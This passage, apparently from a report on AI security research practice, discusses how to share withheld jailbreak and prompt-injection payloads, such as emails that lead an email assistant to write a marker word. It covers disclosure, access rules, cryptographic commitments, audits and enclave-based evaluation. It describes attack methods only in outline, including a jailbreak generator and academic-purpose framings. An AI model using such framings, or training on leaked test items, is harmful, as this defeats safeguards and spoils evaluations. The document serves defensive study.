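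Readers can't use the public labels to check whether a particular skill was malicious, but approved researchers can examine the samples. The registries removed all 157 skills after receiving the evidence, which gives the labels some outside support, though a cautious registry might remove a skill without being sure it was malicious.

The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged but unconfirmed skills and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that their one-minute test hadn't activated. If that share holds for the rest, there were about 3,850 potentially malicious skills beyond the headline figure of 157. These figures are harder to check because the unconfirmed skills aren't in the public release and the request process covers only confirmed ones. Running the software again wouldn't recover the same set, since a later crawl found 12.6 times as many skills.

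### Public code and private attack records

JailBound is a system for generating jailbreaks. A fine-tuned language model writes attack prompts for different combinations of harm, subject area and method, and a search program then tries to strengthen them. Wu and colleagues tested 46 models and published the code and aggregate results, but withheld the attack records, the generated prompts and the fine-tuned models.

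The paper answers "Yes" to both the open-access and safeguards items on the NeurIPS checklist. The open-access answer is fair for the code but overstates access to the data. A reader can inspect and run the search method but, without the original prompt generator, would have to train a replacement. That involves preparing roughly 100,000 training examples, and the new generator may write stronger or weaker prompts than the original.

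The published results allow only shallow checks. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, attacks from the two versions of the search succeeded 18.9% and 29.5% of the time. Readers can confirm that these rates average 24.2%, as the paper reports, but can't check whether the judge classified the responses correctly.

The lack of individual results is a particular problem because Wu and colleagues answer "No" to the checklist item on error bars and significance tests. They report that one version of their search raised the average attack success rate by about 5 percentage points over a simpler method. Readers can't calculate from the averages how much of that gain might be due to chance. With a coded results record like the email team's, they could estimate the uncertainty without seeing any prompts.

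## Governing private access to the withheld materials

A team that puts its payloads in a restricted deposit still has to decide who may open it, and people will request access for different reasons. The developer of the email assistant wants to stop the HERON emails from working. A second research team, whose own emails succeed less often, wants to find out why. An auditor wants to confirm that the original team measured the 30% it published. If all three get the same package, the developer may receive a ready-made training set while the auditor receives too little.

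### A separate channel for each purpose

| | Developer | Other researchers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix the flaw | Reproduce or explain the result | Verify the published claims |
| Materials | The mechanism, the affected versions and a few working examples | The payloads behind a disputed result, or a random sample of them | The complete record, including failed and excluded runs |
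| Timing | Before publication | After publication | Whenever the auditor chooses |
| Keeps a copy? | Yes, of the examples | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Main danger | Test items end up in training data | The payloads leak | The auditor depends on the team it is checking |

Some researchers offer only one of these channels. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks against commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds the prompts that worked and invites researchers to ask the author for them. The author didn't notify the three companies, because the successful prompts used well-known framings, such as a claimed academic purpose, and revealed no new technical flaw. But the author withheld the exact wording because it could help attackers, which is probably reason enough to send it to the companies that could block it.

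Evaluation teams may share too much with developers. If a developer receives a private evaluation dataset, as the Frontier Model Forum's third tier allows, it may be useless for testing that developer's next model. Maple and colleagues would keep the test items private and tell developers only the general reason for a failure and the safety property it affects.

The email team could write five new emails that use the MAIL-02 mechanism and send only those to the developer. This would give the developer working examples to study while keeping the 312 original emails unseen. After the fix, the team could run the originals again. If the five new emails stop working but the originals still succeed 25% of the time, the developer has blocked particular wording and left the flaw in place. This check wouldn't work if the developer had seen the originals.

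### Telling the developer first

In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, sets or negotiates a publication date, and withholds the exploitable details until then. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers found flaws in three systems that let AI agents make purchases. They notified all three security teams on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo, which ended on 4 October. During the embargo, they published a preprint without the exact code locations or the working exploits.

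When the preprint appeared, two of the three teams had not responded. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws had declined the reports about its payment protocol, which were also filed as GitHub security advisories. The researchers had set the date of the full release in advance, so slow replies couldn't delay it.

The right notice period depends on how long the fix takes. A developer may change an email filter within days, but retraining a model can take months. The Frontier Model Forum's example of 12 months allows for slow repairs but leaves other researchers without the evidence for that long. Ninety days fits a conference schedule fairly well. If the email team had reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, the day papers were due for the second USENIX cycle, a 90-day embargo would have ended on 6 May, eight days before authors heard the result.

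Finding the right recipient can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the reporter had used a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms collected only the model's name or left these details to free text.

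A flaw may also fall outside the scope of a developer's disclosure programme. Google's programme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that the policies lagged behind research and real incidents in addressing AI vulnerabilities, though by less for jailbreaks and prompt injection. A team should therefore count the embargo from the day it sends the report. If the embargo period began only when the vendor accepted the report, a flaw outside the vendor's scope could stay under embargo forever.

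These problems multiply when one attack works on several companies' models, because the reporter has to fill in a different form for each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and another group of colleagues, called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that system. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. They must complete only six fields, can fill in up to 30, and then choose which developers, security agencies and databases receive the report.

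Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers and fixed problems they found, but haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Easy distribution is also a risk for a team with private payloads, because every recipient holds another copy and some recipients run incident databases. The email team could send a description and its sanitised example through the shared system, then send working emails only to developers who reply.

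### A request from start to finish

Suppose a doctoral student rebuilds the email test from the public description six months after publication. Her MAIL-02 emails succeed 12% of the time, but the original team reported 30%, so she asks for the original emails. The team could handle her request as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

In her application, she names the items she wants, the question she would use them to answer, and why public material isn't enough. She also lists everyone who will see the emails, where she will store them, and any money or work she receives from an AI developer. The team then looks for the smallest release that would settle the question, which may be fewer than all 312 emails. If the outcomes are independent and the true success rate is 30%, a random sample of 100 would usually give a result between 21% and 39%, which is enough to distinguish that rate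 from 12%.

The team confirms the requester's identity through a contact it finds itself, such as her department's public telephone number, because an impostor can supply a false referee along with a false name. It checks her purpose separately, because a real professor might want the emails for an unsuitable reason. "AI safety research" is too vague a purpose to assess.

Two people decide each application, and at least one of them had no part in the original study. They have 20 working days and must give written reasons for a refusal. The team has published the possible grounds in advance: it can't confirm the applicant's identity, the storage is insecure, the stated purpose doesn't require the text, or the applicant has a conflict of interest that no condition would resolve.

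The student then signs an agreement not to share the emails, print them or train models on them. The agreement shouldn't let the original team veto her conclusions, or the team could admit critics and then silence them. Some researchers will refuse to sign one. *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015) began its search for the code behind computing results with 601 papers. The researchers counted code as unavailable if its authors required a licence or nondisclosure agreement, according to the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* website.

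The team delivers the sample as an encrypted file and logs the date, the version and the identifiers of the emails. It can also add a *canary*, distinctive text that makes a leak easier to detect. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, puts canaries in its evaluations. Adding text to a payload could change its success rate, so the team puts the canary in an extra email that nobody uses in the test. If each recipient gets a different extra email, a leaked file will also show whose copy it came from.

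Her access expires after six months, when she deletes the emails and confirms this in writing. The team can't verify that she has deleted every copy. If she tested the emails on a commercial model, the provider received them too and may have stored them, so the agreement must specify which services she may use and what those services do with their logs.

If the emails leak, the researcher must tell the team within three days. The team can end her access and inform her university, but it can't retrieve the leaked text. It should warn the affected developers and remove the leaked emails from the test. A researcher whose request is refused can appeal within 30 days to someone who took no part in the decision. The team should publish the number of requests, approvals and refusals each year, along with the median response time, so that outsiders can see whether the process works.

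### Copies, viewing sessions and scores

A copy gives the student the most freedom, because she can run the emails in her own harness, change one setting and run them again. This form of access is also the hardest to control.

In a viewing session, the requester reads the emails on a supervised computer that doesn't let her download them. She can check whether the catalogue describes them fairly and whether the judge's verdicts match the transcripts, but she can't test the emails on her own assistant. A viewing session therefore suits an auditor better than a researcher trying to explain why two success rates differ. It offers limited protection against a determined thief, since an email payload may be short enough to memorise.

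She could also submit her assistant and harness to the original team and receive only the score. If the original emails succeed about 30% of the time on her system, her own emails were probably too weak. If they succeed 12% of the time, the difference probably comes from her assistant or harness. She may not need to see any of the emails to answer this question. But the result depends on the original team running the test honestly, so score-only access is a poor choice for an auditor who doubts the team's work.

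Score-only access can also leak the payloads to the submitted system's owner. The assistant has to receive each attack email, so if a developer hosts the assistant, the developer's logs may record every email in the test. The team can avoid this by running the assistant on its own computers, which is practical for open-weight models. A commercial developer would have to supply a private copy or promise not to keep the logs.

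Repeated scores reveal information too. A developer can submit a hundred slightly different filters and keep the one with the best score, even if it is no better at stopping other attacks. To prevent this, the team can limit submissions and withhold scores for individual emails. SecureBio reports only overall statistics so that developers can't identify individual tasks and tune their models to them.

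### What three written policies cover

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a fairly open form of restricted access. The paper collects 1,554 requests for harmful software from four public benchmarks. Five language models had classified each one as a request for working code or for knowledge. The labels and software are to be public, while the text of the prompts goes into a restricted dataset for "bona fide researchers". Recipients may use it to measure refusals, train models to refuse, or study how refusal works inside a model. They may not use it to train models to write more malware, attack computers or evade safety filters.

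The restriction can't do much to keep the prompts secret, because all of them come from earlier public benchmarks. It mainly denies attackers a convenient, sorted collection. Young and Moody commit to deadlines only for removal requests from benchmark authors, not for access applications. When a benchmark author asks for a prompt's removal, the maintainers will reply within five business days and delete the text from the dataset within 30 days, keeping the labels. They can't delete copies that researchers have already downloaded.

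SecureBio's principles mainly govern its relationship with the developers whose models it tests. It keeps a *holdout set* of tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees, and regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on tasks that others have seen. It doesn't give developers the solutions or scoring information for its other private tasks. Developers may not train on any part of its evaluations, and SecureBio says its precautions against harmful misuse would hold even if a developer broke that rule. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but can't have unfavourable results removed. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

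These rules protect the test from developers, but an outside auditor can't check SecureBio's results on the holdout set without seeing it. If SecureBio reported that a model did equally well on both sets, readers would have to take its word for the holdout half.

MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for each system and offers them to authorised auditors and researchers under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues suggest organising such access generally through confidential appendices, secure repositories, outside verification and timestamped submissions. They report one use of the arrangement so far, in which a member organisation reviewed the attack code.

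The table compares Young and Moody's paper, SecureBio's published principles, and the disclosure policy in the MLCommons benchmark report. Young and Moody refer readers to their software repository for the full access policy.

| | Prompt bank | SecureBio | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may get access | "Bona fide researchers" | Developers and other relevant parties can have models tested, but nobody gets the holdout set | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
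| Permitted uses | Three kinds of defensive research | No training by companies | Controlled review |
| Who decides | The maintainers | SecureBio | Not stated |
| Response time | Only for removal requests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grounds for refusal | Prohibited uses, but no complete list | Inadequate protection against harmful use | Not stated |
| Expiry and deletion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
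| Appeal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Words such as "trusted" and "bona fide" let reviewers consider unusual applicants, but they also make refusals hard to challenge. A student can't show that she meets a standard nobody has written down. Without a deadline, the holders of the data can also refuse a request by never answering it.

### Whether "available on request" works

The best-known evidence comes from biomedicine. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019. They requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 14% of those authors replied, and about 7% supplied the data. The researchers reported that this was no better than the rate for authors who had made no such statement.

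Other studies have found similar problems, though rarely such low rates. *Data sharing statements* covers requests to 419 clinical research authors who had said their data were available on request. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* includes five trials that offered data "upon request", but the study's researchers couldn't reach any of the five teams.

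Results are somewhat better in research closer to language models. Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, requested missing code and data for papers presented at a leading conference in 2011 and 2016. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) reports an attempt to recover data and tools from software engineering papers.

| Study | Field | Authors or papers | Replied | Result |
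|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | Biomedicine | 1,792 | 14% | 7% supplied the data |
| *Data sharing statements* | Clinical research | 419 | 33% | 10% were willing to share without further conditions |
| Wieling and colleagues | Computational linguistics, code from 2016 | 141 | About 74% | 36% supplied the code |
| *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* | Software engineering | 40 | 75% | 52.5% completed the request |

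The rates aren't directly comparable because medical researchers have to protect patients' privacy, which seldom matters for software, and because the software engineering team was unusually persistent. It traced five artifacts to people it hadn't originally contacted, and each request took three emails on average. Authors took about 24 days to reply and another 29 to deliver, so a successful request took over seven weeks.

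Wieling and colleagues think even their rate is higher than an ordinary researcher could expect, because a former president of the field's professional association co-signed the emails. Of the 90 failed requests for code from 2016 papers, 42 failed because the authors couldn't share it. Some had changed jobs and lost access, some had used their employer's private tools, and others had lost the files. In another 32 cases, the authors didn't reply, in 12 they promised to send the code but never did, and in four they didn't replace a broken link. Most of these failures had nothing to do with secrecy, and better screening of applicants wouldn't have prevented them.

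There doesn't seem to be an equivalent study of requests for withheld attacks on language models. The nearest evidence from security research concerns public artifacts. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Olszewski and colleagues checked 744 papers on AI and security from four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found artifacts for only 298, or 40%. They could run 46% of those, and 20% of the code repositories they tested produced the published results. These figures don't measure how authors respond to private requests. A payload is usually a small text file that is easy to send, but authors can readily justify refusing because it is dangerous.

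Low response rates are especially damaging to comparisons. If a researcher needs payloads from three teams and each independently has a 36% chance of supplying them, the chance of getting all three is about 5%.

### When authors choose who may check them

A team that controls access to its own evidence can favour friendly reviewers even without acting dishonestly, because a request from a known colleague feels safer than one from a stranger who has criticised the paper. An analysis of more than 12,000 medical studies, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that most of those that planned to share data left the purpose and method to the lead researcher's discretion and gave no timetable.

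*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) reports on 377 email requests. Authors were more likely to answer if they personally knew the group asking. Acquaintances may make clearer or easier requests, so this result doesn't prove favouritism, but it suggests that an informal process will serve well-connected researchers better than outsiders.

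Researchers without an institution are also at a disadvantage if the team treats a university email address as proof of good intentions. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* gives some reason for optimism about ordinary data. In its experiment, 54% of scientists answered requests sent from Gmail accounts, a higher rate than in two earlier studies that used institutional addresses. The studies contacted different groups of scientists, so the comparison is rough. A team willing to send ordinary data to a stranger might also still refuse to send working attacks.

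An independent researcher could supply two referees or examples of earlier disclosures instead of a university's signature. The team could also require less proof for more limited access. Someone who submits an open-weight model and gets back a single score poses little misuse risk, so the team could approve that request after a simple identity check and reserve the full review for people who want copies of the withheld materials.

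Developers have a different conflict of interest, since they could train on the payloads. They might get the payloads indirectly, through an academic whose work they fund, so the application should ask about funding and the agreement should forbid the recipient from passing the emails to a sponsor. Even honest developers need an internal barrier between the people who investigate reported flaws and the people who choose training data.

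The organisation running the test can also have conflicts of interest. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover assessment costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it received funding. People affiliated with Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft helped write the MLCommons benchmark report, and two of the eight tested models came from Google. None of this shows that anyone influenced the results, but Maple and colleagues don't name the member organisation that reviewed the attack code, so readers can't tell whether that organisation makes one of the tested models.

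### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, the US government considered a much larger system of private access. Two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had modified H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December, the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government said it was working on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

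The plan lasted less than four months. In February 2012, the World Health Organization held a technical consultation that included flu researchers and the laboratories involved. According to the meeting report, redacted publication wasn't viable for these two papers. The participants thought it would be difficult to create and regulate an access system quickly under many countries' laws, and public health workers needed the information soon. They preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay to address public concerns.

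The US board reviewed revised versions of both papers at the end of March. It voted unanimously to support full publication of the Wisconsin paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of the Dutch paper. In its published findings, the board said the revised papers didn't appear to give information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might improve the monitoring of flu viruses. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in full in May and June.

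The plan therefore failed because nobody had built the access system before it was needed, and because the board changed its mind about the balance of risks and benefits. That change of mind means the case doesn't show whether the system would have worked. The system would also have been harder to run than one for the HERON emails, since flu laboratories in many countries might have needed the details urgently, whereas only a few research groups are likely to want the emails. But "available on request" leaves open the same questions that held up the plan, such as who would keep the information and who would qualify for it. A security team can answer them before it submits its paper.

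### The case for an independent custodian

An *independent custodian* is an organisation that stores the withheld materials and decides who may see them. It didn't write the paper, doesn't sell the tested system, and follows rules that the authors accepted before anyone applied. A critic of the paper would then have the same chance of access as the authors' friends. The custodian would also keep the materials if the authors changed jobs, which would have prevented some of the failures that Wieling and colleagues found.

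Several existing bodies could do part of this work, but each has limitations. USENIX allows restricted deposits but leaves access decisions to the authors. MLCommons keeps evidence securely, but it also produced the benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already hold the full data from one large attack competition. But as government bodies, they may be reluctant to serve foreign researchers, and some researchers may be reluctant to apply to them.

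A custodian would also be expensive. If it handled 40 requests a year and each took eight hours to check, discuss and record, that would be 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work. It would also have to pay for lawyers, secure storage and appeals, and score-only access would require engineers to run other people's systems. Funding from AI developers might make the custodian hesitate to help their critics, while charging applicants would exclude many of the independent researchers whom the system is supposed to treat more fairly.

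Storing the withheld materials with a custodian could weaken security, because one break-in could expose the payloads of dozens of teams. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports on its servers by default. A custodian can't do the same, because its purpose is to store the material. It may also become too cautious, since people will blame it for a leak but are unlikely to notice a replication that it prevented. Deadlines and published refusal rates would put some pressure on it to be less cautious.

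The custodian would have much less work if the authors answered ordinary requests themselves. It would keep an encrypted copy and intervene only if the authors disappeared, missed the deadline or refused someone who appealed. If four of the 40 requests reached the custodian each year, it would have about 32 hours of review instead of 320, although contested cases would probably take longer than average. A break-in would be less serious if the authors and a third party each held part of the decryption key, with a rule for releasing the authors' part if they stopped responding.

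## Checking results when the evidence stays private

Most readers of the paper will never open the HERON emails, even if an independent custodian holds them. They may worry that the team replaced weak emails with stronger ones after publication, scored some runs wrongly, or ran the whole test five times and reported the result it liked best. Outsiders can check for some of these problems without making the emails public.

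### Committing to files without publishing them

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string called a *digest*. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, or to work out an unpredictable file's contents from its digest.

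The email team can use this to make a *hash commitment* to each withheld file:

1. The team generates a long random value $r$ and puts it in front of the file $m$.
2. It computes the digest of the two together, $c = \text{SHA-256}(r \,\|\, m)$, where $\|$ means "followed by".
3. It publishes $c$ somewhere that records the date and that the team can't edit, such as a permanent archive. It keeps $r$ and $m$ private.
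4. Months later, it gives $r$ and $m$ to an auditor, who computes the digest and compares it with the published one. If the two match, the file hasn't changed since the team published $c$.

Without the random value, an outsider could find some of the files by guessing. Suppose someone suspects that a MAIL-02 email consists of one of 200 openings, one of 200 instructions and one of 50 endings. An ordinary laptop could hash all two million possible emails within seconds and look for a match. A file containing only a verdict would take two guesses. With a 256-bit random value, the outsider would have to guess that too, which isn't feasible. Each file needs its own random value, because an auditor who learned a shared one while checking a single email could use it to test guesses about all the others.

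The team may want to show an auditor one transcript out of 1,000. It could publish 1,000 digests, one in each row of its results record, but a *Merkle tree* lets it publish just one. The team commits to each transcript separately, joins the commitments in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the resulting digests, and continues until only one digest, the *root*, remains. With four transcripts and a hash function $H$,

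$$\text{root} = H\big(H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2) \,\|\, H(c_3 \,\|\, c_4)\big).$$

To reveal the third transcript, the team hands over $m_3$, $r_3$, $c_4$ and $H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2)$. The auditor computes $c_3$, combines it with $c_4$ and then with $H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2)$, and checks that the result matches the published root. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other three transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, the team needs to supply only ten digests with the one it reveals, because ten rounds of pairing can cover up to 1,024 files. The team should also publish the number of transcripts in the tree. Otherwise it could commit to 1,200 and later choose which 1,000 to acknowledge.

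### Auditing a random sample

Once the team has committed to its records, an auditor can check whether the verdicts are right. Reading all 1,000 transcripts would be slow and would expose every email, but a random sample is often enough. If a share $e$ of the verdicts is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen records include at least one wrong verdict is

$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of catching an error when 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the auditor needs

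$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - e)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so 59 records will do. (The formula allows the auditor to draw the same record twice. Drawing 59 different records out of 1,000 gives a slightly better chance, about 95.6%.) Rarer errors take more work. If only 1% of the verdicts are wrong, the auditor needs 299 records.

Finding no errors in 59 records is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the verdicts are wrong, but the full set could still contain almost 50 mistakes. If 50 failed attacks were recorded as successes, the true success rate would be 25%, not the reported 30%. An auditor who suspects this kind of exaggeration can limit the sample to the 300 recorded successes. Fifty false successes would be a sixth of that group, so checking 17 records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

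The auditor should draw the sample at random after the team publishes the commitment. If the team chose the sample, it could pick records it knows to be correct. If it learned the auditor's choice before publishing the commitment, it could correct those 59 records and leave the rest alone. If the two sides don't trust each other, they can agree beforehand on a rule that turns a future lottery draw into record numbers. A record that the team can't produce should count as an error, since otherwise the team could claim to have lost records it knows are wrong.

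The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong verdict. This is easy in the email test, where the auditor only has to look for HERON in the log. Jailbreak tests are harder to audit this way, partly because their judges make many mistakes. With a judge as unreliable as the one that Maple and colleagues used, an auditor would almost certainly find an error somewhere in 59 records, so finding one would mean little. Estimating the error rate and comparing it with the one the team published would be more useful, but 59 records are too few for a precise estimate. Three errors would give an estimated rate of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 14%.

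### Recording every run

A digest can't show that a team made its record honestly. The team could invent 1,000 consistent transcripts, commit to them, and pass both the digest check and the sampling audit. It could also run the real test five times, delete four sets of transcripts, and commit to the fifth.

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) want conferences to require a record that authors can't later alter or deny. Their tool, K-Veritas, monitors an experiment while it runs. Authors start it by adding a short command before the one they normally type. The tool hashes the source files before and after the run, captures everything the program prints, and measures processor, memory and graphics chip use every second. At the end, it computes one digest of the whole session and sends only that digest to an outside service,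 which signs it. The authors never hold the signing key, so they can't edit a record and sign it again.

Signing alone wouldn't stop a team from submitting its best run and hiding the others, so K-Veritas registers every run with the service as soon as it ends, even if it failed or was interrupted. Keita and Homan call this *anchoring*. The final record shows how many runs there were and how many the authors kept. If the email team ran its test five times with the tool and kept only one run, readers could ask what happened in the other four.

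Keita and Homan admit that anchoring doesn't cover runs made outside the tool. The email team could try five versions of its test in private, then use K-Veritas only for the version that gave the best result. Publishing the plan before the experiment makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Someone who controlled the computer's operating system could also give the tool false measurements, and anyone who stole the signing key could sign anything.

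The hardware measurements are probably less useful for security tests than for training runs. One evaluation in the tool's public registry lasted 1.8 seconds, too short for the tool to determine whether the computer's activity looked like real work. A test of a commercial model would have a similar problem, because most of the computing happens on the provider's machines while the team's own sits idle. The provider's bill could partly make up for this. If the published runs account for 7,200 model calls but the provider charged for 36,000, an auditor should ask what the other calls were for, though the explanation may be innocent, such as debugging.

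K-Veritas can also record what an AI agent does, which suits the email test better. It adds each action of a chosen type, such as a tool call, to a log before the action takes effect. Each entry $e_j$ gets a digest that depends on all the earlier ones,

$$\ell_j = H(e_j \,\|\, \ell_{j-1}),$$

and the outside service signs the last digest. If the team later deleted the entry in which the assistant wrote HERON, the later digests would no longer match.

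The registry held only 43 records when Keita and Homan described it, and they built the tool they are assessing. They claim only that it makes results harder to fabricate. An author can now invent a result in a text editor, but with the tool would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

Careful record-keeping helps even without an outside service. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested attacks on AI shopping agents and kept a ledger to which their software only adds entries. Each entry records one model call's identifier, token counts and cost, and the location and SHA-256 digest of the raw response. Anyone can recalculate the paper's tables by rescoring the stored responses, which costs nothing and requires no access to the models. Because these responses are public, the digests only help readers notice a damaged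 or altered file. Their use here doesn't show whether digests can replace evidence that readers can't see.

Louck and colleagues also use digests for a collection of ordinary product descriptions, some of which they can't redistribute for licensing reasons. They publish the identifiers, a digest of each text and a script that rebuilds the collection, so another team can confirm that it has exactly the same texts. The email team couldn't do this because nobody else has a source from which to rebuild its emails. It could still keep the same kind of ledger in private.

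### Having someone else run the tests

All of these checks begin with records the original team made. A much stronger check is for an outside team to run the private emails itself, because this produces new records. The outside team should first compare the emails with the published commitments, so that the original team can't hand over a better set than the one it tested.

If the outside team uses the original harness, it will repeat any mistakes in that harness, such as the undelivered payloads that Shaw found. Building a second harness reduces that risk. If the team also writes its own emails, the test becomes a replication in ACM's sense, but a different result is harder to explain.

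The outside team also needs access to the model, which a developer can refuse before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

A developer that agrees to a test may still record the private prompts in its logs. The evaluator could ask for the model's weights instead, but developers guard these closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay private.

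### Running the test in a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a digest of the software in the enclave. This signed digest, an *attestation*, lets people elsewhere check which program is running before they send it anything.

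For the email test, the team and the developer would agree on a program that runs the assistant and counts successes. They would start it in an enclave and each check the attestation. The developer would then send the model and the team would send the emails, both encrypted. The program could confirm that the emails match the team's earlier commitment, run the test, release the success rate and delete everything else. This would keep the emails hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the team.

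The agreed program may contain secrets, such as the developer's method of running its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

The first trials involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and the partners spent the rest writing the evaluation and agreeing to run it.

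In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. Their design lets a customer confirm later that the model they are using is the one that was tested. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, a 48-fold difference. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a graphics chip, while the enclave roughly doubled the price. Users also had to trust Amazon, which supplies the secure hardware.

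The prototype could fit only a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits. Evertz and colleagues found that compression can greatly change the attack success rate, so a score from such an enclave might be a poor estimate of the full model's score.

Enclaves with graphics chips are much faster. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. On eight graphics chips, the enclave's protections increased running time by 6.7%. The increase was 33.4% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, mainly because their software sent many more instructions between the processor and the graphics chips. The article appeared on the blog of Tinfoil, the company whose platform hosted the test, so independent measurements would be welcome.

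### The Gemini pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced a trial in which the developer and the evaluators both had information to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

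In the AILuminate test, the model's responses left the enclave, not just a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This is probably better than relying on an automated judge that nobody can check, but outsiders have to trust AVERI's verdicts, and Google can't dispute a verdict on a response it can't read.

Trask and colleagues don't publish the scores or the price of the test. They say the system adds less than 5% to the computing work, but they take that figure from an earlier NVIDIA article and didn't measure it in the pilot. In their experience, the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

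The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design intends. In principle, an enclave keeps its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In the pilot, Google made the model, ran the cloud, and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code. The test still protected the prompts better than an ordinary commercial interface would.

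An attestation also can't show that the agreed program measures the right thing. A judge that counts every log entry as a success would produce the same wrong results inside an enclave.

### Outside readers of redacted reports

Enclaves help little when the private evidence is mostly prose, such as a company's argument that its model is safe. An outside reviewer can instead read the complete document and say publicly whether the redactions are fair. Without that review, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing result.

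METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). METR received drafts with and without the redactions, followed up on the report's arguments, and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions "justified on balance by publicly-stated rationales" and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately.

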